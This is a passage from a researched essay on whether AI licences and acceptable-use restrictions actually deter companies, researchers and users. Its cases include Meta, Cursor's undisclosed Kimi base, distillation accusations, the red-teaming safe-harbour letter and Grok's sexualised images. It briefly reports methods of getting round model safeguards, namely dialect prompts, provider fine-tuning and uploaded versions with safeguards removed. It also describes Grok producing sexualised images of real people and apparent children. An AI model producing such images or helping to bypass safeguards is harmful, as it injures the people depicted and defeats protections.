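The oldest evidence of how companies read a use restriction comes from a joke clause written in 2002. Douglas Crockford, who popularised the JSON data format, released software under a standard open-source licence with one sentence added: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." No court could say with confidence what that sentence forbids. SPDX's *JSON License* reproduces the text.

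Lawyers took the "Good, not Evil" condition seriously anyway. In a talk quoted on a mailing list of Debian, the volunteer project behind a free operating system, Crockford said that about once a year a lawyer at IBM wrote to ask for a special licence (*Re: The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil* (2010)). IBM was fairly sure that it would not use the software for evil but couldn't promise the same of its customers. Crockford wrote back giving IBM and its "customers, partners, and minions" permission to use JSLint, a tool for finding errors in code, for evil.

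Other people wrote that they wouldn't use the software because, although they didn't think their project was evil, somebody else might. Crockford told the audience that the licence was evidently stopping the evildoers. Larger organisations also avoided the licence. In 2009 Google's code-hosting site removed a project that carried the clause, and in 2016 the Apache Software Foundation barred software under the licence from its projects.

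The IBM story is a comic anecdote told by the licensor, but the decisions by Google and Apache are documented. A clause that nobody had enforced changed what large organisations did, even though none of them was planning to do harm. Its vagueness probably helped, because a lawyer can easily confirm that a project doesn't involve nuclear weapons but can't confirm that it complies with a ban on evil. IBM resolved the problem by negotiating, as Kagan and Scholz recommended for firms that find a rule unreasonable, and only had to write a letter.

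Meta's ban on military use led to negotiation, and in November 2024 the company announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Booz Allen and Anduril. Its acceptable use policy still banned military use by everyone else. Three days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers with military ties had built on an older Llama model, evidently without asking Meta for permission.

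A defence contractor could have downloaded Llama and used it on a closed network without Meta ever knowing. The waiver suggests that large contractors wanted permission first. They sell to a government that audits them, and a dispute over rights to a component could hold up a contract worth far more than the model. The waiver does not show how much military work the ban had prevented. On the day of the announcement, Scale AI, one of the companies on Meta's list, presented a version of Llama 3 adapted for defence, so at least that firm must have started earlier, presumably with Meta's private consent.

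Such arrangements may be common. Klyman notes that a developer can sign a separate contract with a weapons manufacturer whatever its public policy forbids, and that in January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a line banning "military and warfare" uses as it sought partnerships with armed forces. A company with something to offer can sometimes negotiate an exception to a use restriction. A small firm with the same lawful project may have to give it up because Meta will not respond to its request.

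### Shut out of Europe

With Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, Meta began withholding licences for its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people living in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta had blamed the decision on unpredictable European regulation. People in Europe may still use products that others have built with the models. All the Llama 4 models released in 2025 were multimodal, so the exclusion covered the whole family.

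This clause restricts who may use a model rather than what they may use it for, but it would be a good test of whether companies obey licences. The excluded companies are easy to identify, their use of the models would otherwise be lawful, and they can get the files because other users have posted adapted copies on Hugging Face. If European firms did not use the models, the licence would be almost the only explanation.

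There is almost no public evidence of what European companies did. Executives of several, including Spotify and Ericsson, signed an open letter that month, a few days before the release, warning that Europe would miss out on open multimodal models. Firms that expected to ignore the exclusion would have had less reason to complain. But Meta was behind the letter and the signatories wanted looser regulation in general, so it is weak evidence of what their engineering teams did. Many firms could also switch easily to Mistral's models or Alibaba's Qwen family, so a European company that never used Llama 4 may have been obeying the licence or may just have preferred another model.

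Counting the companies that use Llama 4 in Europe would not settle the matter either, because a firm that breaks the clause has good reason to keep quiet. A San Francisco company did keep quiet about its choice of model, though the case involved a different kind of duty.

### Cursor and the missing name

Cursor makes a popular programming tool. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a coding model, without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours a developer called Fynn routed the tool's traffic through a program that could read it and found an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception with its previous model, and it soon did so again.

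Kimi's licence is permissive except for one requirement aimed at successful companies. Willison quotes the K2 version, which requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the model's name. According to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*, the K2.5 licence has the same revenue threshold, and Cursor exceeded it but mentioned only Composer 2 in its interface.

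Moonshot first raised concerns about a possible violation. It then congratulated Cursor in a public post, which Willison reproduces, and described Cursor's access as "part of an authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI, which hosts models. It is not publicly known whether that partnership released Cursor from having to display the name. VentureBeat says only that Cursor "may not originally have been meeting" the requirement.

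Whatever the contract allowed, Cursor's conduct is evidence against the idea that an identifiable company with lawyers will be careful about a licence. Jurisdiction seems a poor explanation, because an American company valued at about 29 billion dollars is an easy target for a licensor, even one based in Beijing. Inattention might explain part of it. A co-founder called the omission a mistake, and an engineer can know which model the company started from without having read the clause about the interface.

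VentureBeat attributes Cursor's omission of the base model's name to rivalry. Investors valued Cursor as a company that does its own AI research, and government and business customers were growing wary of Chinese technology. Cursor had done a great deal of the work itself. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports the company's statement that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base. But that is harder to explain in a launch post. Concern for reputation is supposed to make companies comply, but here it gave Cursor a reason to leave the name out.

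Publicity also led Cursor to correct the omission. The company confirmed the connection within hours, without a lawsuit, and promised to name its base model next time. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says the company chose it after testing candidate models on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted the company's own code. Publicity may be the most realistic sanction an open-weight developer has against a well-known firm.

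The display clause requires attribution, which anyone can check by looking at whether the screen says Kimi. A use restriction would have been much harder for Fynn to check. Intercepted traffic might reveal which model a company runs, but it would seldom reveal that the company is using the model to make employment decisions without human oversight.

### Training on a rival's answers

In February 2026, a month before Moonshot had to decide how to treat Cursor, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the accounts also evaded its regional restrictions.

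Training one model on another's output is called distillation. A ban on distillation is a use restriction, unlike the duty to display a name. Such bans are very common, even among developers that disagree about weapons and elections. Of the 30 policies that Klyman examined in 2024, six explicitly forbade training on the model's outputs and another 16 forbade using the model to build a competitor.

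OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025, saying it had seen evidence of distillation, but it gave no comparable figures. In the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek denied having taught R1 to reason by copying the output of OpenAI's models, but said that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some AI-generated text. Early press reports of Anthropic's accusation included no reply from the three laboratories. Anthropic is an interested party and took its figures from its own logs, and outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to particular companies.

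If the figures are right, the firms acted deliberately, since nobody opens thousands of false accounts by accident. The average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account also suggests that they were trying to avoid notice. They would be calculating firms in Kagan and Scholz's sense, and the loss of their accounts would do little to deter them. If each account had cost 20 dollars to open, losing all of them would have cost 480,000 dollars, a small sum for a company training a large model.

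Jurisdiction explains part of it. Anthropic could sue in California, but collecting from a company whose staff and assets are in China would be slow at best. The legal threat would be fairly weak against an American company too, since Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training a competitor to do worse in US courts than any other restriction. The bigger difference may be that a public accusation would hurt American laboratories more, because they buy from, sell to and recruit from one another.

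Rivalry seems to be the most important reason companies break these restrictions. In every account, the sanction was modest, while the gain was a better model in a race where a few months' lead matters. A ban on competing with the licensor targets its competitors, who have the strongest reason to break it. The ban could deter a bank that has a Claude subscription and no plans to build its own model, but such a bank would not have distilled a model anyway.

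### Duties that everybody forgets

Most breaches of AI licences probably happen without anyone weighing the consequences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models and datasets on Hugging Face came with the paperwork their open-source licences require. The three licences it covered, MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause, don't restrict what people do with the material, but anyone who passes it on must include the licence text and the copyright notice.

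Of 4,077 models labelled with one of the three licences, 132 (3.2%) had both. The researchers then looked at the 15 verified organisations with the most followers whose material was in the sample, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Intel. Seven of their 462 models and datasets had both, and 12 of the 15 organisations had never included the licence text.

"Non-compliant" is slightly misleading for some of these. Google cannot breach its own licence by leaving the licence text out of a model it made. The omission leaves other people unsure what they are allowed to do, but it is a breach only when the publisher is passing on somebody else's work. The researchers' other test comes closer to measuring breaches. They checked 2,104 cases in which an application used a model with complete paperwork, and found the model's copyright notice in 121 (5.75%).

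Even that figure probably exaggerates non-compliance. The researchers identified applications by finding code that loads a model, but such code often downloads the files from Hugging Face when it runs. An application that contains no copy of the model may owe no notice. The researchers also counted a notice as preserved only if its wording matched the original, ignoring punctuation and capital letters.

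Yet the pattern does not look like defiance. Including a licence file takes little effort and gives away nothing to a competitor, and jurisdiction can't matter much when the offenders include the largest companies in California. The same audit found both the licence text and a notice in 74.2% of applications on GitHub, where programmers expect to see a licence file. Hugging Face asks for the licence as a label on the model's description page, and people seem to think that filling in the label is enough. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the design of the two sites shapes these habits, which is only a hypothesis but a sensible one. In Kagan and Scholz's terms the firms are incompetent, and an upload page that added the file automatically would improve compliance more than lawsuits would.

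The audit did not cover licences with use restrictions, so it does not show that companies ignore those restrictions at the same rate. Managers are unlikely to hear about a missing text file, but a plan to use a model for military work or medical decisions will usually be discussed in several meetings. The indirect effect could still be serious, because if publishers treat restrictive licences as casually as permissive ones, a company further down the chain that would have obeyed a ban may never see it.

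### Universities and the people in them

A university resembles a cautious company in most of these respects. It has lawyers and ethics committees, depends on grants and its reputation, and often buys access to AI models for thousands of people. If one laboratory broke a provider's terms, the whole campus could lose access. If a developer wrote to the vice-chancellor about a breach, the university would probably stop it within a week.

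A doctoral student can download a model's weights onto a laptop or pay for a private subscription without the university knowing. Students also differ in how much they have to lose. Someone hoping for a job at OpenAI has good reason not to annoy the company, while a student in the last month of a history degree might lose only a 20-dollar account and open another. Leaving aside the rare insider who wants to cause mass harm, licence restrictions can deter the institution in nearly every case but its members only sometimes, mostly when the institution is likely to find out.

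The evidence is better for researchers who test AI models for faults. To find out whether a chatbot will help with fraud or produce racist text, a tester has to request those things, which the terms forbid. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Klyman and other colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They argued that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action if they did this work or published the results. More than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter. According to Klyman's summary of the findings, none of seven major developers with acceptable use policies gave researchers a comprehensive exemption.

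Under the proposal's legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed rules on disclosing what they found. A technical safe harbour would protect the same people from losing their accounts. This second protection matters at least as much, because account closure is the sanction providers actually use, and a researcher locked out mid-project may lose months of work.

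Hundreds of academics signed the letter asking for protection from these terms, so at least some researchers probably feared them. This makes the letter some of the clearest evidence that use restrictions can deter people, although these people were trying to make the models safer. As with most petitions, the signatories had something to gain from describing the threat as serious. The letter also doesn't establish how many projects researchers abandoned.

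Many researchers carried on despite licence restrictions. Klyman cites ten works on ways around developers' safeguards, including prompts written in uncommon dialects and retraining through a provider's own interface. Some of these researchers may have had permission, but Reid Southen, a film artist, did not. Southen documented how readily Midjourney reproduced images from well-known films, and published the results with Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor. Midjourney closed Southen's account without a refund. Southen opened another, found more examples, and lost that account too.

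Southen had no ethics committee to satisfy and no university account to put at risk. A university researcher with the same idea might have waited months for the legal office to reply. To make use of this institutional caution, Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let trusted universities and non-profit organisations decide which researchers should get protected access. An institution with a reputation to lose would then vouch for people the developer doesn't know.

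## Careless and tempted users

Many people who break an AI provider's terms probably don't know what the provider objects to, unlike Southen, who knew what Midjourney objected to when he opened a second account after losing the first. Suppose a provider forbids customers to screen tenants with its chatbot, and two landlords each paste in ten applications and ask which to accept. One has never heard of the rule, while the other came across it but decided that nobody would check.

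The two conversations look the same in the provider's logs, but the first landlord is a careless user, who breaks a licence term through ignorance or inattention. The second is a tempted user, an ordinary person who knows or suspects that a use is forbidden and might do it anyway if it seems safe.

A threat cannot deter the careless landlord until someone explains the rule. A conformist in Pogarsky's sense would then stop, but a landlord who carries on becomes a second tempted user. Reminding tempted users of the ban achieves little, though a real chance of losing their accounts may deter them.

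A landlord who suspects there is a rule and deliberately doesn't look it up counts as tempted, but could truthfully tell a researcher that they had never read the terms. Studies of who reads terms can therefore show how many people might be careless, but not how many would stop if they knew the rule.

### Who reads the terms

The 0.2% figure that Newman and Sawicki cite for online contracts appears to come from *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014), which tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sold software online. The study tested an argument from law and economics that a few customers who read the terms are enough to keep sellers honest. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

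The data are from 2007, and people still comparing products have little reason to read a contract they may never accept. People signing up have more reason to read it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students could accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did. Everyone then had to go through the terms of service, which would take an average adult about 16 minutes to read. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, with a median of 14 seconds.

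The researchers had planted two traps in those terms. One allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and the other required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Among the students, 93% accepted the terms and 98% missed the traps. More students refused the terms than noticed the traps, so some must have refused for other reasons.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the study with 500 Americans aged 50 and over in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, using terms that asked for a kidney instead of a child. The older group spent longer on the terms, about 81 seconds, and 83.4% accepted them. These participants were paid to take a survey and knew they could delete the account afterwards, so some may have clicked through a page they would have taken more seriously on a real site. This is unlikely to explain most of the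 result.

The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which nearly 80% of people who got only a link to a policy ticked the box without opening it. Another group saw the 451-word policy itself and looked at it for close to a minute, roughly half the time needed to read it properly. This gives providers some reason for hope, because people will apparently give some attention to a short text already in front of them.

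The NameDrop clauses could have hurt readers, so readers had a reason to look for them. They have less reason to read a list of forbidden uses. Most customers have no plans to build a weapon or run a fraud, and a person who glances at the first few lines of an acceptable use policy could easily conclude that it does not apply to them. They could then miss a clause that does, such as one on tenant screening, which may be twenty lines further down.

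### What users of AI know about the rules

There is less evidence on AI services, and most of it concerns privacy. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with 21 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support. Thirteen said they never read privacy policies, and only five had tried to. Seven wrongly believed that US health-privacy law protected their conversations.

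The sample is tiny, but people tend to exaggerate how much they read, so thirteen may be too low. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a survey in which 65% of Americans over 50 said they read privacy policies. In their own experiment with that age group, 77.6% agreed to one without opening it.

People who skip the terms don't seem to learn the rules very well from an employer or a university either. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) reports a survey of 65 people in a software organisation. Of these, 41 were not aware of any policy on AI, 18 had heard of one but were unclear about the details, and six said they knew it and followed it. The survey did not establish whether the organisation had a policy.

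*Knowing the Rules Is Not Enough* (Bischof, Schön and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 151 students at a German university, whose department had introduced guidelines on AI that year. Most of the students used AI tools, mainly through private access, and over half were unsure whether their own use complied. Awareness of the rules was only weakly to moderately associated with use. The rules may have been too vague to change much, or some of the students who looked careless may have been tempted, so learning the rules made no difference to them.

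Workplace rules may at least improve what people know. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT in their jobs. Those whose organisations had policies on such tools knew more about how ChatGPT stores and processes data, although knowledge was low overall. Careful organisations may also hire careful people, so the policies might not be the cause of the difference.

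None of these surveys asked about a provider's use restrictions, but a student who doesn't know their own department's rules is unlikely to have read OpenAI's. Users who once read the terms may not know the current ones, because providers revise them and, as *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) points out, users probably don't read the updates.

### Restrictions that disappear on the way

Many people use AI through an application that someone else built on an open-weight model. They never visit the model's page, so they depend on the application's developer to pass the restrictions on, as flow-down clauses require.

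Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, measured how often the licence gets that far. They traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub. They identified the training data from the models' descriptions, and found the applications the same way as in their audit of missing copyright notices. They used scanning software to identify each application's licence, and grouped the licences by the kind of duty they impose. One group is for licences written for AI, such as OpenRAIL and Meta's Llama licence.

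Where the dataset, the model and the application all had a known licence, applications kept the model's AI licence only 4.2% of the time. In most of the other cases, the application had a permissive licence, which allows almost any use. StarCoder, a widely used model for writing code, has an AI licence, but of the 321 applications built on it that had a known licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's.

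The 4.2% excludes applications with no declared licence, where a user would not see the restrictions either. A quarter of the chains in which the model had a known licence ended in such an application. For example, an application built on SOLAR, a language model whose licence prohibits commercial use, declares no licence. Another developer could put that application into a paid product without being told that SOLAR's terms forbid this.

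An application whose licence omits a model's restrictions has not always breached the model's licence. The application's licence covers the code that its author wrote, and AI licences commonly allow that code to have different terms as long as the model's own terms come with it. A developer could put the MIT licence on the code, list StarCoder's bans in the instructions, and still be counted as having dropped them. As with the missing notices, some of the applications may also contain no copy of the model. The figure of 314 applications is therefore not a count of breaches. But a user who checks the licence of one of them will find no sign of a ban, and can easily become a careless user of StarCoder.

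By comparison, permissive licences persisted through 95.1% of complete chains. Developers may put a permissive licence on nearly everything they publish out of habit, in which case an application built on a permissively licensed model will usually have a matching licence whether or not anyone checked.

Copyleft licences survived 39% of the steps from model to application. This figure is more informative because copyleft also requires developers to pass the terms on. Programmers have worked with copyleft for decades and have tools that warn them when a component uses it, while no comparable tool traces use restrictions from Hugging Face to GitHub. This difference suggests that many developers lose AI restrictions because nothing reminds them to pass them on, though copyleft models may also attract developers who already believe in sharing on the same terms.

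*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit by Jewitt's group with data up to April 2025, found that 35.5% of the links from model to application removed restrictive terms. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 4.2%, because it is a share of all links with known licences, including links from models that had no restrictions to lose. The closer equivalent in the older data is the survival rate of AI licences, which was 0.4%. The apparent improvement from 0.4% to 4.2% probably means little, because the newer study covers only models with declared training data.

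The 35.5% rate also depends heavily on what counts as a violation. The rate for the same links was 3.2% under a compatibility table from an EU licensing tool, which largely leaves out AI-specific terms. Almost all the violations are cases where a permissive licence replaced an AI licence.

Restrictions can disappear before an application developer sees the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tended to move from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones as people adapted each other's work. Sometimes the new licence departed from the terms of the original.

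All of these studies track licence labels and don't measure misuse. An application that dropped StarCoder's licence may never do anything the licence forbids. The chain study also covers an unusual part of Hugging Face, because only 7.1% of models there declare their training data. Publishers who declare it may be more or less careful about licences than the rest.

### What developers say they look for

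Few researchers have asked people who reuse models whether they care about the licence. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 95 developers who had built applications on Hugging Face models. Of the respondents, 34.7% said the licence was critical to their choice of a model, and slightly more said the same of its size, and of its documentation. The percentages for this question fit 72 answers better than 95, so the 34.7% is probably 25 people.

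When the developers were asked to choose their three main worries about reusing a model, 23.2% included licence violations and 42.1% worried that the model would not perform as advertised.

AI licences survive surprisingly rarely, given that a third of surveyed developers think the licence is critical. Developers who take licences seriously may avoid StarCoder and choose a model under Apache 2.0, so they never appear among the 321. Others may check the licence only to find out whether they can sell their product, which they can usually tell from the label without opening the list of forbidden uses. The one-third figure may also be too high, because only about 5% of the people invited took part, and those who answer a survey on model documentation may care more about paperwork than those who ignore it.

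Jewitt and colleagues advise publishers who need compliance to add contractual terms or gated access, which makes people agree to conditions before they download a model. This would inform the developer who downloads StarCoder, but people who use the finished application would still depend on that developer to pass on the terms.

### Grok and the bikini pictures

Ignorance explains much less of what happened with Grok around New Year 2026. On 29 December, users of the social network X got a feature that let Grok alter photographs of real people. According to a wire report carried by LexisNexis, they made requests such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes". They did this from their own X accounts, and the company that runs both X and Grok could see the requests and close the accounts.

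The terms already prohibited much of this. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* banned violating a person's privacy, depicting anyone's likeness "in a pornographic manner", and sexualising or exploiting children. xAI could suspend or terminate the accounts of users who broke the policy.

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, at least 41% of the total, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, analysed a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made in eleven days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the centre classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, which implies about three million in all. It estimated that some 23,000 appeared to show children.

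Neither total shows how many images broke the rules. The centre included pictures of people in swimwear or underwear and did not examine the prompts or original photographs or check for consent, so the three million could include a picture a man made of himself in a bikini as a joke. Even a user who had read the policy might have argued that a bikini is not pornographic. The privacy clause probably covered a stranger's photo, but few people would have thought of it.

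Innocent mistakes are much less likely to explain the images of children, because nobody needs to read a policy to know that sexualising a child is forbidden. Some of the 23,000 images may be misclassified, and one person could have made hundreds, but a good number of users evidently did something they knew was wrong, using accounts the company could link to their other posts. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) had reported on such images on 2 January, a week before the first restriction.

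These users should have been fairly easy to deter, because Grok posted many of the results in public and the company hardly needed to search for them. But people could also see others making the same requests and apparently getting away with it. Stringer's findings on drink-driving suggest that this makes punishment seem less likely. Musk's own bikini picture added to that impression. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that he also reposted pictures of other people in bikinis, including Bill Gates.

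Convenience mattered too. The New York Times reported that the burst of images in those few days exceeded whole collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. Tools for making such pictures had existed for years, but many of the people who used Grok had probably never bothered to find one. They gave in to temptation when making a picture took one short sentence on a site they already had open.

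The company first restricted the feature to paying users, on 8 or 9 January. The flow of sexualized images then slowed but did not stop, according to *Millions of Sexualized Images on X in Days, New Estimates Suggest* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings. The paywall may have worked partly by denying access to the many people who wouldn't or couldn't pay. It may also have deterred some people, since a payment card links a name to the account. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

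On 14 January xAI announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The measure relied purely on denial. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) notes that it applied to paying users as well.

The centre's count ended before the restrictions began, so there is no matching estimate of how far the numbers fell. The clean-up was incomplete. Of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample, 29% were still accessible on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Months later, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports.

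The episode is good evidence that a written ban does little when the product readily does what the ban forbids and nobody seems to lose an account over it. Most people judge what is allowed by what the product will do. If Grok will undress a stranger in a photo on request, users who haven't seen the policy will assume this is allowed, and those who have will assume the company doesn't mind.

The xAI case is much weaker evidence about bans that a provider enforces. The total xAI later gave for accounts suspended in 2026 doesn't show how many were suspended in early January, or whether other users heard about it. A few hundred well-publicised suspensions in the first two days might have changed what other users expected. As with Ergo, the numbers also leave out anyone the rules deterred.

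The company has since made the ban more explicit. SpaceXSI's current *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons", so a user can no longer claim that a bikini falls outside the wording, at least if the request undresses a real person. The block on editing does more to stop the many users who will never open the policy.

Open-weight image models have no such block once downloaded. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined models adapted to imitate particular individuals and shared on sites such as Civitai. Many were probably intended for, or at least capable of, making sexual deepfakes, which Civitai's terms were meant to prevent. But the terms applied to how a model was advertised, so publishers, who may have read them closely, could comply with the wording by leaving out explicit sample pictures. Civitai did not appear to remove such models on its own initiative.

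## Anonymous users and professional criminals

Someone who downloads an open-weight image model can use an invented name, and the developer will probably never learn who they are. That person could be a novelist who would rather not discuss a violent chapter with an AI company, a teenager faking pictures of a classmate, or a fraudster. Anonymity is therefore very weak evidence of what someone intends.

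Professional criminals, such as members of a ransomware gang, have chosen to make their living from crime long before they come across a model's licence. Some aren't even anonymous, because the police know their names but can't arrest them in the country where they live.

Deterrence depends partly on identifying the user. Anonymity prevents this and removes the threat of a lawsuit, because a developer can't collect damages from someone it can't find. An anonymous person may still worry about being identified, and may have a job and a family to lose if that happens. A professional criminal has usually accepted the risk of prison, keeps money where a court can't easily take it, and can switch to another model in an afternoon.

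Many people who feel anonymous online can be traced to their household through their internet address, and a warning can deter them by reminding them of this. Researchers have tested such warnings on several kinds of anonymous people, but apparently never on users of an AI model.

### Warnings at the door of a fake website

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 528 men aged 18 to 32 who tried to enter a decoy website. The site seemed to offer free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. A third of the men, chosen at random, went straight to the landing page, and 60% of them tried to go further. Others first saw a text warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear under 18 is illegal, and 43% of them carried on. Among men whose warning also had an animation, 38% carried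 on.

The text warning therefore deterred more than a quarter of the men who would otherwise have continued, and the animated version deterred more than a third. The difference between the two could be due to chance. Both effects are large for a few words on a screen, but most of the men who wanted to get in still tried.

Fear may not have been the reason, because the message informed the men about the law. A careless person might stop on learning that something is illegal, without thinking about the police. A second decoy trial does more to separate these possible reasons. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 419 people looking for "barely legal" pornography to five conditions. One group saw no warning. The others read about harm to viewers, harm to victims, the ability of police to trace internet addresses, or the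 possible illegality of the material. The messages about the police and the law had the clearest effect, so at least some of these visitors were probably thinking about getting caught.

Both trials took place on the ordinary web, where people are less hidden than they feel. Tor, a network that conceals its users' internet addresses, is a harder test. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) summarises an experiment on a Tor search engine, where more than 3 million searches for child abuse material triggered a warning over 140 days. Each warning linked to an anonymous self-help programme, and the wording influenced how many people followed the link, so even well-hidden people evidently read such messages. This is weak evidence about deterrence, however, because an offer of help is not a threat, and someone who opens a self-help page may still continue searching.

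### Intruders who are already inside

People who break into computers have gone further than someone still deciding whether to enter a website. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments on computers set up solely to attract intruders. Some machines showed every successful intruder a banner warning of monitoring and of criminal and civil penalties, and the rest showed no banner. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502.

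The banner made intrusions significantly shorter, but it did not make intruders leave at once or make intrusions less frequent. Criminologists call this pattern restrictive deterrence, where offenders carry on but do less, or do it faster, to reduce the risk. The effect on repeated intrusions was weaker on computers with a lot of bandwidth, perhaps because a fast connection is more useful for sending spam or launching attacks.

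Later experiments examined what intruders did after breaking in. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, found that a message about surveillance made intruders less likely to type any commands during longer first visits. On later visits to the same computer, the likelihood depended both on the message and on whether intruders had typed commands there before. Testa, Maimon and colleagues, in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, found that a banner discouraged intruders with an ordinary user's access from looking around the system and changing who could open its files, but had no effect on those who had gained an administrator's powers. Administrators can often delete the records of what they did, so these intruders may have felt safe, or they may have been more experienced.

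Some of the visitors were probably automated programs, which a banner cannot deter, so the averages may understate the effect on humans. The nearest equivalent with an AI model would be a user who sees a warning and asks the model for less. That might reduce the harm slightly, but the developer of an open-weight model would not see it.

### Customers for online attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a rival's game connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks cheaply, and many of the buyers are young people who play online games. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police action.

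From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling young men who searched for booters that booter attacks were illegal. During that period, attacks on British targets levelled off while attacks on American targets kept rising. Something other than the adverts may have caused the difference between the two countries, and the records show where the victims were but not where the buyers were. According to Collins (2019), who summarised the study of these attacks for Cambridge University, both the agency and the FBI have used the research to plan their work against booters.

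Help Net Security's *Targeted online messaging dissuading young gamers from getting involved in cybercrime* reports that arrests had less effect, reducing attacks for only about two weeks, and that earlier research had found most booter operators unconcerned about the police. Booter customers may have been unusually easy to discourage. Daniel Thomas, one of the researchers, said that "even people running booter services think that booting is lame."

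Police in several countries began a larger operation in December 2022, seizing booter websites in two waves. *Assessing the Aftermath*, by Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, found that over half of the sites from the first wave returned, typically within a day, but with 80 to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40% after the first wave, for about six weeks at most, and the second wave had little effect. Customers seem to have been much easier to deter than the sellers, most of whom registered a new web address and carried on.

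### When the record companies sued

None of these warnings came from a private company threatening a civil suit. The closest precedent for that is the American record industry's campaign against people who shared songs online, which reached the courts in September 2003. The companies could see a sharer's internet address but had to get the name from the internet provider. When they stopped in 2008, they had taken action against roughly 35,000 people, many of whom settled for a few thousand dollars.

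Sudip Bhattacharjee and three co-authors tracked more than 2,000 file sharers early in the campaign and published the results in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2006. Sharing fell after the legal threats, but a substantial amount of music remained available. In surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year.

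Some of those people had probably just stopped admitting it. In 2004 Thomas Karagiannis and colleagues measured traffic on the internet's main links for *Is P2P Dying or Just Hiding?* and found no sign that file sharing was dying. Newer programs disguised their traffic, so measurements that relied on the old technical signs missed much of it. Some sharers had evidently responded to the lawsuits by becoming harder to find.

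The campaign is still the best evidence that a company can frighten ordinary people who think they are anonymous. But the record companies had undisputed copyrights and a statute that allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a person wilfully infringes. They could also see the infringement happen, because sharing a song means offering it to strangers, which running a model at home does not require.

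If Amazon wanted to make an example of someone over Ergo, it would have a better chance against people who upload versions with the safeguards bypassed than against people who download them, because Hugging Face has an account for every uploader. A court might order Hugging Face to hand over whatever details it holds.

### What a licence file lacks

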